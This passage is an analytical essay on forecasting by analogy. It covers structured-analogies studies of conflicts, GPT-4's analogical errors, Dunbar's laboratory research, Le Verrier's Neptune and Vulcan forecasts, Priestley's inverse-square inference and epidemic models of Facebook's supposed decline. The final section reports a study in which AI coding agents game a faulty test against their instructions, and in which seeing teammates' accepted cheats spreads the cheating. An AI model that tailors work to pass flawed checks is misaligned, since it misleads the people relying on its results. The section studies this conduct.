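| Average, each conflict counting equally | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

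The unaided experts did little better than choosing from the list at random. Structured analogies produced more accurate forecasts in seven of the eight conflicts and reduced the share of wrong forecasts from 68 to 54 per cent.

Green and Armstrong used a permutation test to check whether this could be luck. If the method made no difference, each conflict's gap between the two percentages could just as easily have gone the other way. There are 256 ways to assign a direction to eight gaps, and 11 of them give a total at least as favourable to analogies as the real one, a probability of 0.04. Someone with no prior reason to expect analogies to help would also count totals at least as large in the other direction, which gives about 0.09.

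Experts who could think of at least two analogies were more accurate than those with only one (56 per cent, against 38). Accuracy was also higher when the expert, or someone close to them, had been involved in the case rated closest (49 per cent, against 37). When experts had both two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest, 60 per cent of forecasts were correct, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. Experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than the others, and discussing the problem with colleagues did not help.

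The fixed rule also did better than the experts' own judgment. After filling in the form, the experts made their own forecasts, and 42 per cent of these were correct. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies. Only 25 per cent of those forecasts were correct, whereas the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time with the same analogies.

Each forecast was simply right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the experts were suitably confident. Green (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, returned to data on forecasting conflicts and found that probabilities were no more skilful than single picks. But Green based that comparison on absolute error, which favours single picks because, unlike the Brier score, it rewards forecasters for claiming certainty.

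### What the experiment can and cannot show

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random because they considered it unnecessary when seeking expertise. They sent out equal numbers of each form at first, but fewer people returned the longer analogy form, so most later requests were for that one. The people who completed it may have been more careful or better informed than those who only ticked an outcome.

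Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who received the analogy form but could not think of any analogies. Green and Armstrong moved these experts to the unaided group because they had not used the method. The published counts imply that in two conflicts, the takeover bid and the dam, all the unaided forecasts came from experts who had been moved. The largest gain in the table, from 50 to 92 per cent, therefore comes from comparing experts who could recall a similar case with those who could not.

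The same counts allow a stricter comparison in the other six conflicts. If the structured-analogies group includes everyone who received the analogy form, whether or not they thought of an analogy, it averages about 43 per cent, against about 32 per cent for the remaining unaided experts. Moving the 44 forecasts therefore did not create the advantage. This makes the result more credible, though it does not remove the doubt about who chose to answer.

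There are only eight conflicts, and two of them strongly affect the averages. Without the dam and the players' strike, the averages are 36 per cent for structured analogies and 31 per cent for unaided judgment. Removing a method's two best results is harsh, but a different set of eight conflicts could easily have included none like them.

The 60 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the 46 per cent figure because it rests on only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. Green and Armstrong also divided the experts in several ways, and this subgroup combines the two divisions that raised accuracy most, although they had expected one of these, direct experience, to help. A new sample would probably give a lower figure. Experts who can list several cases may also know more about such conflicts in general, and that knowledge could explain part of their accuracy. The criterion is still practical,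 because an administrator can count an expert's analogies before anyone knows the outcome.

It is also unclear how informative the similarity ratings were. When Green and Armstrong counted all 210 usable analogies equally, instead of taking each expert's top-rated one, accuracy fell from 46 to 40 per cent, which suggests that the top-rated analogies were better than the others. But three versions that weighted the analogies by their ratings scored 39, 40 and 39 per cent, no better than the equal count. Weighting should have improved accuracy if the ratings were informative throughout the scale.

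### Later tests

Armstrong and Green (2017), in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, state that structured analogies were 41 per cent more accurate than unaided judgment in the eight conflicts. Across all the experts, however, structured analogies reduced error by 21 per cent. A 41 per cent reduction matches only the subgroup with 60 per cent accuracy, whose share of wrong forecasts was 40 per cent instead of 68. Armstrong and Green also report an average error reduction of about 40 per cent across ten tests, eight of which are these conflicts. Replacing 41 per cent with 21 lowers that average to well under 30 per cent.

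The other two tests in that average had very different results. In a 2012 study by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, raters picked similar films from a database to forecast the box office revenue of 19 unreleased ones. After adjustments for advertising and sequels, their errors were less than half those of regression models. The other test, on government policies, showed a gain of only 8 per cent.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports 55 experts' forecasts about two schemes in an EU country, one that subsidised laptops for university students and one that trained parents in internet safety. The five questions included what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop (87 per cent did). Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty recalled and rated analogies but then made their own forecasts. This variant,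 called semi-structured analogies, omits the fixed rule that had outperformed the experts in the conflict study.

The average error was 95 per cent of the true value for unaided judgment and 87 per cent for semi-structured analogies, hence the gain of 8 per cent. That gain comes entirely from one question, about how many weeks it would take for half the students to join the laptop scheme. On the other four questions together, the analogy group's average error was higher, at 72 per cent against 65. Even on the question about weeks, the unaided experts with the most expertise were off by only 1.9 weeks on average, compared with 5.1 for similar experts using analogies, so these results provide little evidence that analogies helped.

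Five experts who discussed their analogies face to face reduced the error by 54 per cent compared with unaided judgment. But all five had high expertise, and their individual forecasts before the discussion were already about a third more accurate than those of the unaided group. With only one such group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the analogies, the discussion or the choice of members. Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that experts who recalled two or three analogies, or rated theirs as very similar, tended to be more accurate, which agrees with part of the conflict study, though most of their experts recalled one or none.

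Nikolopoulos later worked with Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami on *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave business students a disguised description of a European space mission and asked what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve, with five ranges to choose from. Unaided students were right 23 per cent of the time, students using semi-structured analogies 27 per cent, and discussion groups 57 per cent. Random guessing would give 20 per cent. The same students used all three methods in that order over about a week, so they had more time to think before each attempt, and the groups had internet access. Everyone answered the study's other two questions correctly, so the comparison depends on a single question. The paper also repeats the 40 per cent average error reduction from the earlier summary.

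The later studies give good support for analogies only for films, where a database supplied the candidate analogies. For conflicts, the original experiment is still the main evidence.

### People and GPT-4

People can use only the analogies that come to mind, and they have to reject those that do not fit. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) compared 199 business students with 60 separate runs of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, using the version available in September 2024.

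Participants first read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams of radiation from different angles, which spares the healthy tissue. In the other, shipwrecked sailors credit dolphins with pushing them to land, but dolphins push people in all directions and only those pushed towards land survive to tell the story. Each participant then tried to solve one of two business problems. In one, a factory needed supplies that neither the roads nor the railways could carry alone. The solution was to split them between several routes, as the doctor split the radiation. In the other, a voluntary training course had excellent results among the employees who finished it but failed when it became compulsory, because those who disliked it had dropped out of the trial. After a first attempt, participants received a hint that they could use one of the stories.

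The researchers measured two things about the stories that participants said they had used. Precision is the share of these claims in which the story was the right one for the problem. Recall is the share of cases in which a story was the right one and the participant claimed to use it. These are the results after the hint:

| Participants and story | Claimed it when it fitted | Claimed it when it did not | Precision | Recall |
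|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, radiation | 12 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| People, dolphins | 18 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, radiation | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

People mostly missed analogies that would have helped, while GPT-4 accepted analogies that did not fit. GPT-4's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because it claimed to use both stories almost every time, and always claiming both would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 here. Before the hint, GPT-4 never claimed to use either story, while people's recall was 0.06 for the radiation story and 0.22 for the dolphin story, with precision of about 0.4 and 1 respectively.

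When GPT-4 used the wrong story, it was usually because of a superficial resemblance. For example, it took the dolphins as a reason to consider underwater drones for the coastal factory. When people made mistakes, they more often carried over the wrong causal pattern. One student reasoned that the training course, like a strong beam of radiation, had worked on its target but damaged everything around it.

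Puranam and colleagues suggest that language models could propose analogies and people could select among them. There is some support for having people select, since they distinguished between the stories in the experiment and GPT-4 barely did. But the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 can find useful analogies itself, because it was given both stories. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4.

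The results also show that people's and models' accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable evidence of whether an analogy helped produce an answer. Before the hint, 14 of GPT-4's 15 answers to the training problem contained the right explanation, yet none mentioned the dolphins. GPT-4 may simply have known that dropouts distort a trial. On the factory problem, correct answers rose from 1 out of 15 before the hint to all 15 after it, so the story probably did help there.

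### The record of a method and the record of an analogy

The 46 per cent in the conflict study is an average score for forecasting from experts' analogies, taken over many analogies, good and bad. It is useful for deciding whether to ask experts for analogies, but it does not show whether the bank takeover was a good guide to the telecoms bid. Judging that comparison would require a series of forecasts derived from it, and it produced only one. Similarly, evidence about whether analogies usually improve forecasts would not show whether evolution is a good model of AI training.

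A method's record can still provide a starting probability for a new analogy if people produce that analogy in the same way as the earlier ones. Green and Armstrong's work on climate change shows how much this condition matters. They collected 26 past alarms about environmental harm, coded how each had turned out, and planned to use a fixed rule to forecast the outcome of the alarm over global warming. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the procedure but disputed the coding of the two cases he knew well. One was the warning that radon in homes causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had coded it as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon protects people, and Gelman regarded that as a minority view.

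In the conflict study, the experts chose the past cases and matched their outcomes without knowing how the new conflict had ended. In the global warming study, the researchers did the coding themselves, on a question where they had already taken a public position. A reader of Gelman's post pointed out that they had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate. With that coding, a rule that copies its forecast from past cases could never produce a forecast that the warnings about global warming were right.

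## Analogies in laboratories and in the search for the planet Vulcan

Green and Armstrong had to ask their experts for analogies. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists use them unprompted, spending a year in the 1990s in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. As Dunbar explains in *How scientists think* (1997), the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, so interviews and notebooks were poor evidence. The weekly laboratory meetings were better because everyone had to reason aloud as one member presented recent work and the others questioned it. Dunbar recorded the meetings on audio or video tape and interviewed the presenter before and after each one.

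Two people independently coded the analogies in 16 of these meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted an analogy whenever a scientist drew on another body of knowledge to explain or change a concept, but not when someone merely remarked that two things were alike. They found 99 analogies, with 2 to 14 per meeting.

| Purpose | Source in the same organism | Source in another organism | Source outside biology | Total |
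|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 | 45 |
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Repair a faulty experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 | 99 |

All but two of the analogies drew on sources close to the target. One of the two compared a method of copying DNA to a monkey that eventually types Shakespeare, to warn that a result might be due to chance. Both were used to explain something, not to form a hypothesis.

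Of the 57 analogies to other organisms, 31 began with a computer search. A scientist who did not know what a gene did would search a database for a gene with a similar sequence. If the matching gene's function was known, the scientist inferred that the new gene might do the same. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, add that the scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike the participants in many memory experiments.

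The scientists soon forgot these analogies. Dunbar asked one researcher four times, over nine months, how the laboratory had made a discovery, and the researcher never recalled the analogies from the meeting. Histories of science that rely on memoirs and notebooks therefore probably leave out most of the analogies scientists used in their work, and may overstate the role of vivid ones. Some historians doubt, for example, that an analogy with the solar system helped Ernest Rutherford work out the structure of the atom. A frame's track record compiled from recollections has the same problem, since people may have forgotten the comparisons that led nowhere.

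### Suggesting experiments and forecasting well

More than half of the 99 analogies helped to form a hypothesis or to plan or repair an experiment. Dunbar did not count how many of the hypotheses were right, so the study does not measure how well the analogies predicted results. The nearest evidence comes from Dunbar and Lisa Baker's analysis of four meetings in one laboratory. The scientists reported results for 70 experimental conditions and had no prediction for 30 of them. Of the other 40 results, 18 were unexpected, although 8 of these fitted the hypothesis and were surprising in some other way, such as the size of the effect. Twelve of the 18 surprises led to new hypotheses.

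One such surprise came from a project on an autoimmune disease, in which immune cells attack the body's own tissue. (Dunbar disguised the details.) A researcher was studying a disease in hamsters because it resembled diseases in rabbits and people. One type of immune cell caused disease in the heart and another caused it in the joints. The laboratory expected each type to travel only to its own organ, but both types turned up in both places. The scientists concluded that entering an organ and starting a disease there were separate processes, not one as everyone had assumed. The comparison between species had led them to a valuable experiment, even though their forecast was wrong. The error came from an assumption about how the cells choose an organ, not from the comparison.

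An analogy can be good for suggesting experiments but poor for forecasting their results, or the reverse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that matching sequences point to the right function for three genes in ten, while a blind guess would be right once in a hundred. A laboratory that tests ten of these suggestions will discover about three functions, far more than it would by guessing. But a scientist who gave each suggestion a probability of 0.9 would have an expected Brier score of 0.57, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A colleague who used the same analogy but gave each suggestion a probability of 0.3 would have an expected score of 0.21.

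An analogy can suggest useful experiments even when its forecasts fail, so the amount of research it prompts is not a reason to trust its forecasts. Whether useful leads or accurate forecasts matter more depends on the consequences of being wrong. A biologist with inexpensive tests can tolerate seven bad leads in ten, but a government that has to act on a single forecast cannot tolerate that error rate.

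### Near and distant sources

Dunbar's counts show which analogies scientists used, but not whether the near ones were better. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, tested this on OpenIDEO, a website where the public proposes solutions to social problems such as electronic waste. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as solutions to similar problems elsewhere, and then post proposals that cite the inspirations they built on. A panel of designers and specialists shortlists the proposals it considers most creative, judging both novelty and usefulness.

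The study covered 12 problems and 2,341 proposals, of which 707 cited at least one inspiration. The panel shortlisted 16 per cent of those 707 and 8 per cent of the rest. Chan and colleagues measured how far each inspiration was from the problem using a statistical model that sorts texts by topic according to which words occur together. They compared distance with success, allowing for differences between authors and problems, the number of comments a proposal received, and how many shortlisted proposals it had built on.

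Proposals that drew on nearer sources were more likely to be shortlisted. Each extra unit of average distance, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the log-odds of being shortlisted by 0.40, which would reduce a 16 per cent chance to about 11 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in log-odds runs from 0.09 to 0.71, which corresponds to a reduced chance of between about 9 and 15 per cent. The pattern was much the same across all 12 problems.

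This was not an experiment, and people who choose distant sources may differ from those who choose near ones. Earlier studies had conflicting results, and many had a dozen or fewer participants per group. Chan and Schunn (2014) cite several in which distant analogies helped people produce more highly novel ideas, so distant sources may be worth the effort when novelty is the main aim. A panel's shortlist measures how promising an idea looks, which is closer to an analogy's value in suggesting experiments than to its accuracy in forecasting.

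### Neptune

In astronomy, one very near analogy produced a famous success and a famous failure. By 1845, Uranus was moving further and further from the path astronomers had calculated. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recalculated how much Jupiter and Saturn should disturb it and found that the remaining gap was too large to be an observational error.

Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier looked for the cause of the unexplained disturbance in Uranus's orbit. Some astronomers had begun to doubt that Newton's law of gravitation held exactly so far from the Sun. Le Verrier thought that changing the law should be a last resort, because earlier proposals to change it had always failed under closer study. He also rejected a large moon, a comet, and resistance from the ether, a substance then believed to fill space. The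 remaining explanation was a body that pulled on Uranus continuously. Known planets disturb one another's orbits, so by analogy an undiscovered planet could be disturbing Uranus.

Le Verrier used Newton's law to turn this comparison into a definite forecast. On 31 August 1846 he presented an orbit for the new planet and placed it at a longitude of 326°32′ (its direction from the Sun, measured around the plane of the Earth's orbit). He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory, who received the letter on 23 September and found the planet that night at a longitude of 327°24′. The error was 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree. A direction chosen at random would come that close about once in 200 attempts.

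Other parts of the forecast were much less accurate. Le Verrier calculated that the planet would take 217 years to circle the Sun, with limits of 207 and 233 years, but the true figure is about 165. His estimate of its mass was roughly twice the real one. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet argued that Neptune could not be the planet Le Verrier had calculated, and proposed another planet beyond it, Hyperion, to account for the differences. Le Verrier replied that he had placed Neptune too far away but had also made it too heavy, and that these errors largely cancelled out in its pull on Uranus. No other error could have compensated for a wrong direction. This is a good explanation of why the direction was more reliable than the distance, but his limits for the period were still far too narrow.

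The English mathematician John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in 1845 but had not published it. François Arago, who had urged Le Verrier to study Uranus, argued that Adams deserved no mention because a history of science should rely only on publications whose dates are certain. That was harsh on Adams, but a scorer needs a similar rule. Even if the date of Adams's forecast were certain, it would not count as a second success for the analogy, because both men predicted the same planet from the same irregularities.

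### Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the known planets should move it 526.7 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He compared this with 21 records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848, and found that the perihelion had to move 38 arcseconds per century faster. With that one change, the calculated times of the crossings agreed with the recorded ones to within a second.

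The extra motion would disappear if Venus were about a tenth heavier than astronomers believed. But a heavier Venus would also change the tilt of the Earth's axis relative to its orbit faster than observations allowed. Le Verrier suggested instead that an unseen planet was circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. He was puzzled that nobody had noticed it passing in front of the Sun, so he also considered whether many smaller bodies could be responsible.

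That December, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited without warning, questioned Lescarbault, examined his instruments and came away convinced. On 2 January 1860 he told the Academy of Sciences in Paris about the new planet, which became known as Vulcan. But the astronomer Emmanuel Liais had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the time of Lescarbault's sighting, with a stronger telescope, and had seen nothing. Le Verrier announced dates for further crossings, but the planet did not appear. Astronomers searched during eclipses for decades, until photographs from three expeditions by the Lick Observatory in California persuaded most of them by 1908 that Vulcan did not exist.

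*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet with 1/17 of Mercury's mass could not have caused the displacement. To cause it, Vulcan would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might then have seen it since antiquity.

The anomaly was real, and Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915 by replacing Newton's law of gravitation. The new theory adds 43 arcseconds per century to the predicted motion of Mercury's perihelion. Le Verrier had called changing the law a last resort, but it turned out to be the right change. In Duhem's terms, one of the premises behind each failed calculation was false: the list of planets for Uranus, and the law of gravitation for Mercury.

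### The score after one case and after two

We can score the analogy by asking whether astronomers will find a planet that accounts for the unexplained motion. Suppose the unseen-planet frame implies a probability of 0.9 in both cases, a rival frame that attributes the motion to a flaw in the law of gravitation implies 0.1, and the baseline is 0.5. Nobody stated these numbers at the time, but they are a reasonable reading of two confident positions.

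| | Unseen planet | Changed law | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding a planet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score after Neptune | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Brier score after Neptune and Vulcan | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

After the discovery of Neptune, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the unseen-planet frame over the changed-law frame. Vulcan's absence multiplies this ratio by 1/9 and brings it back to 1. Both frames now score worse than the baseline, because each once gave a high probability to an outcome that did not occur.

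These scores ignore how close Le Verrier came to Neptune's position. A random guess has a 1 in 180 chance of placing a planet within one degree of its true longitude, so a frame that gave such a match a probability of even 0.5 would earn a ratio of 90. But this is evidence for a particular planet and for the calculation that located it. It hardly bears on how often unexplained motions are caused by unseen planets, which is what mattered for Mercury, because Neptune was only one case, however precisely Le Verrier located it.

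A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much one case should count. If every frequency from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, then:

probability of success in the next case = (past successes + 1) / (past cases + 2)

The estimated probability is 2/3 after Neptune alone and 1/2 after Neptune and Vulcan. Someone keeping score in 1859 therefore had reason to think that a planet was more likely than not, but no reason to be nearly certain.

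That person also knew that nobody had seen the planet. A faint, slow planet beyond Uranus could easily escape notice, but one inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes appear as a dark spot on the Sun, which observers had been watching for generations. If there was a 50 per cent chance that such a planet would have gone unnoticed until 1859, the probability that it existed falls from 2/3 to (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3), which is 1/2. Babinet's Hyperion would have lowered this probability further. Astronomers had generally sided with Le Verrier against Babinet, so by 1859 explaining discrepancies with new planets had one success and one probable failure.

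Le Verrier could point to a longer record, in which every earlier attempt to blame the law of gravitation had failed. That was a good reason to give a new law a low probability. But it did not establish that there was a planet, because a discrepancy can also come from a wrong mass, a calculation error or a cloud of small bodies. For 1859, I think a probability of about 0.5 for a single planet is fair, though the exact figure is hard to defend. I would put most of the remainder on these other causes and only a little on a new law.

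The score also depended on when the scorer settled the question. A scorer who settled it in January 1860 would have recorded a second success, because Le Verrier, France's leading astronomer, had questioned a witness and announced a discovery. But Le Verrier was effectively judging his own forecast. A rule requiring independent observers to see the planet again would have prevented the mistake.

Pluto raises a similar difficulty. The American astronomer Percival Lowell used small remaining irregularities in the outer planets' orbits to argue for a planet beyond Neptune, and Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto during the resulting search in 1930. It looked like another success until astronomers discovered a moon of Pluto in 1978, which let them calculate that Pluto's mass was far too small to have caused the irregularities. Lowell's reasoning had led to a fruitful search, but the planet he predicted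 did not exist.

### Priestley's inference from gravity to electricity

Newton's theory of gravity also inspired a sounder analogy. Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so at twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong. Priestley proposed in *The History and Present State of Electricity* (1767) that electricity follows the same law, nearly two decades before anyone published direct measurements of how electric force varies with distance.

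Joseph Priestley's analogy between electrical attraction and gravity came from an experiment that Benjamin Franklin had asked him to repeat. Priestley electrified a tin vessel and hung two small balls of pith, a light plant material, inside it on an insulating glass rod. The electricity would have moved the balls if they had hung outside the vessel, but it did not move them deep inside. Priestley recalled that if the Earth were a hollow shell, a body inside it would not be pulled to one side more than another. He asked whether one might therefore infer that electrical attraction obeys the same law as gravity.

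The reasoning depends on a special property of the inverse-square law. Picture a point inside a thin, uniform, spherical shell, and two narrow cones that spread from it in opposite directions. Each cone cuts out a patch of the shell. If one patch is three times as far away as the other, it is three times as wide and three times as high, so it contains nine times as much matter. Under an inverse-square law, each piece of that matter pulls one ninth as strongly, and the two patches balance exactly. In general, if the force falls off as 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance, the pull of a patch is proportional to:

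r² × 1/rⁿ = r²⁻ⁿ

A patch's pull is the same at every distance only if n is 2. With an inverse-cube law the nearer patch would pull harder, and with a force proportional to 1/r the further one would. The same argument applies to the whole shell, because pairs of cones in every direction cover all of it.

Priestley was right to put his conclusion as a question. His vessel was not a closed sphere, and charge can move on metal while the matter of a rigid shell stays in place. Pith balls would also not visibly respond to a very small force, so the experiment could not distinguish an exponent of 2 from, for instance, 2.01. Others explained the effect differently. Franklin, for example, wondered whether the opposite sides of the vessel repelled each other's electricity and drove it to the outside.

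Measurements later confirmed that the electric force follows an inverse-square law. In the early 1770s Henry Cavendish used one metal sphere inside another to show that the exponent was within about 0.02 of 2, though he did not publish the result. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published measurements of the force between small charged balls, made by balancing that force against the twist of a thin wire.

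An inverse-square law was a plausible guess in 1767. The historian William Whewell wrote in 1858 that finding the law for electricity was a smaller step than finding it for gravity, because Newton had already shown how to explain nature through forces, and people saw at once that this approach suited electricity. A baseline forecaster might have given the inverse-square law a fair probability without any experiment, which would reduce the credit Priestley's analogy deserves.

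The mapping was sound because the observed similarity was linked to the inferred one. In the source, the absence of force inside a shell depends on the inverse-square law and would not hold under other simple laws. Seeing the same absence in the target was therefore much more probable if electricity followed that law than if it did not. Mercury's extra 38 arcseconds had no such link to a planet. A planet of the right mass and distance could produce them, but so could a ring of small bodies or a slightly different law of gravity, and Le Verrier could not determine the cause from the number alone.

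## Contagion: the forecast of Facebook's decline and the spread of cheating among AI agents

Le Verrier could turn his analogy into a precise forecast because Newton's equations came with it. People who liken a trend to an epidemic can also borrow equations. The standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into three groups: S people are susceptible and could catch the disease, I are infected, and R have recovered and cannot catch it again. The groups change at these rates:

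dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one infected person infects others when everyone they meet is susceptible. If only a fraction S/N is susceptible, the rate falls to βS/N. The recovery rate is γ, so an illness lasts 1/γ on average.

The number of infected people grows only if βS/N is greater than γ, which means (β/γ) × (S/N) is greater than 1. That product is the number of people one infected person infects before recovering. If β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1 per day, each case leads to three more at the start, and the outbreak shrinks once less than a third of the population is still susceptible.

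### Facebook as a disease

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, applied this model to social networks. In their mapping, people who might join are susceptible, active users are infected, and people who have left or refuse to join have recovered. Joining fits the analogy well, since people usually join because their friends have. Leaving fits less well. Patients recover after a typical time whatever other people do, but users expect to stay indefinitely and lose interest when their friends do. Cannarella and Spechler, who were graduate students at Princeton University, therefore made leaving contagious too:

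dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

The new constant ν measures how quickly people who have left draw others away. The equation for S stays the same.

With this change, as long as a few people start in the recovered group, that group can only grow, and each departure makes the next more likely. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that every network in their model must eventually decline. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, later built a version that starts with the same exponential growth but allows any proportion of users to remain in the long run. We therefore cannot predict from a network's early growth whether it will collapse.

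Companies rarely publish detailed data on user activity, so Cannarella and Spechler used weekly Google searches for "MySpace" and "Facebook" from January 2004. Adding contagious leaving to the standard model reduced the squared error of its fit to the MySpace data by about 75 per cent, although it also added one adjustable number, the initial size of the recovered group. This fit was accommodation, since MySpace had already risen and fallen.

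Searches for Facebook had been falling for only about a year when Cannarella and Spechler extended their best-fitting curve into the future. It dropped to 20 per cent of its peak around the end of 2014. They also drew an earlier and a later curve, with squared errors at most 15 per cent larger, and these reached 20 per cent in July 2014 and February 2016. They concluded more loosely that Facebook would lose 80 per cent of its peak user base between 2015 and 2017, so the fairest deadline for scoring the forecast is the end of 2017.

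The three curves show how little the data constrained the model. The share of people who start in the recovered group is about one in a billion in the early curve and about one in 2,400 in the late curve, yet both fit almost equally well. Cannarella and Spechler pointed out that without the search data after 2012, the model would also have allowed a Facebook that stayed the same size forever.

### The reply and the result

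Facebook's data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor answered within a week with a parody. They extended trends in Google searches to forecast that Princeton would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021, and that the world would run out of air by 2060. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* reproduces much of the parody.

The parody included none of the company's own figures on how much people were using Facebook. Searches for a website are also a better guide to its use than searches for "air" are to the atmosphere. But the objection to the data was sound. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) explains that people used to reach Facebook by typing its name into Google, but by 2014 most of them opened an app on their phones instead, so searches could fall while use grew.

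Facebook reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013, 1.39 billion a year later, then 1.59 billion, 1.86 billion and, at the end of 2017, 2.13 billion. That is a gain of 73 per cent, compared with the forecast loss of 80 per cent. Daily users rose from about 757 million to 1.4 billion over the same four years.

*Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011) had already offered a rival frame, comparing Facebook's users to a population that grows more slowly as it approaches the limit of what its surroundings can support. This frame implies a plateau, not a collapse. Suppose the epidemic frame gave a probability of 0.9 to an 80 per cent loss by the end of 2017, and the population frame gave 0.05, though neither paper stated such a number. Because the loss did not happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5 in favour of the population frame. This is only a small success for that frame, since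 a baseline that continued the growth in users would have done just as well on this question.

The forecast failed because it used searches to estimate the number of infected people. User numbers were still rising, so a model fitted to them would have had no decline to extend. The assumption about leaving was also partly at fault, because it made a collapse certain and the data affected only the predicted date.

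Even MySpace may not have collapsed because leaving spread from user to user. *Modeling Website Popularity Competition in the Attention-Activity Marketplace* (2014) fitted a model of two competing sites and estimated that a change Facebook made in July 2008 cut the average time people spent on MySpace by 88 per cent. In the model, MySpace's daily audience would have stayed stable without that change. But the model also attributes Facebook's growth largely to word of mouth, so the comparison between joining and infection still holds.

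### One contact or several

The epidemic equations assume that a single contact can be enough. If each contact passes something on with probability p, independently of the others, then someone with k contacts catches it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, people need to see several others do something before they do it themselves. Someone might repeat news after hearing it once, but join a risky protest only after several friends have joined.

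In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that simple and complex contagion spread best through different networks. In a clustered network, a person's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Simple contagion spreads more slowly there because many of a person's contacts already have it, and faster when random links reach distant parts of the network. Complex contagion often needs clustering, because two neighbours who have adopted something are then likely to share a third neighbour, who sees both of them. If everyone must see at least two adopters before adopting, a single case cannot start an outbreak in either network.

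### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work with little human direction. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid registered the design and analysis of each experiment in advance, and ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked, and about four fifths of it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

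Each agent received a programming problem with tests to check its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The teammates had produced these cheats, rather than the experimenter, so part of the difference could be because some problems were easier to cheat on than others. Vaid addressed this in later experiments by planting a cheat in some agents' records but not in others'.

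One of these experiments varied the number of accepted cheats, so it can be used to check the formula for simple contagion. The last column below gives the percentage I would expect after three cheats if each had the same independent effect as the first.

| Model | No cheat in record | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
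| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 | over 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 | 89 |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the first cheat roughly halved the share of honest agents, from 83 to 42 per cent. If each of the next two cheats had also halved it, about 11 per cent would have been honest, but 32 per cent were. Later cheats had less effect than simple contagion implies, perhaps because some problems are hard to cheat on however many examples an agent sees. Complex contagion fits even worse, since it implies that the first cheat has little effect.

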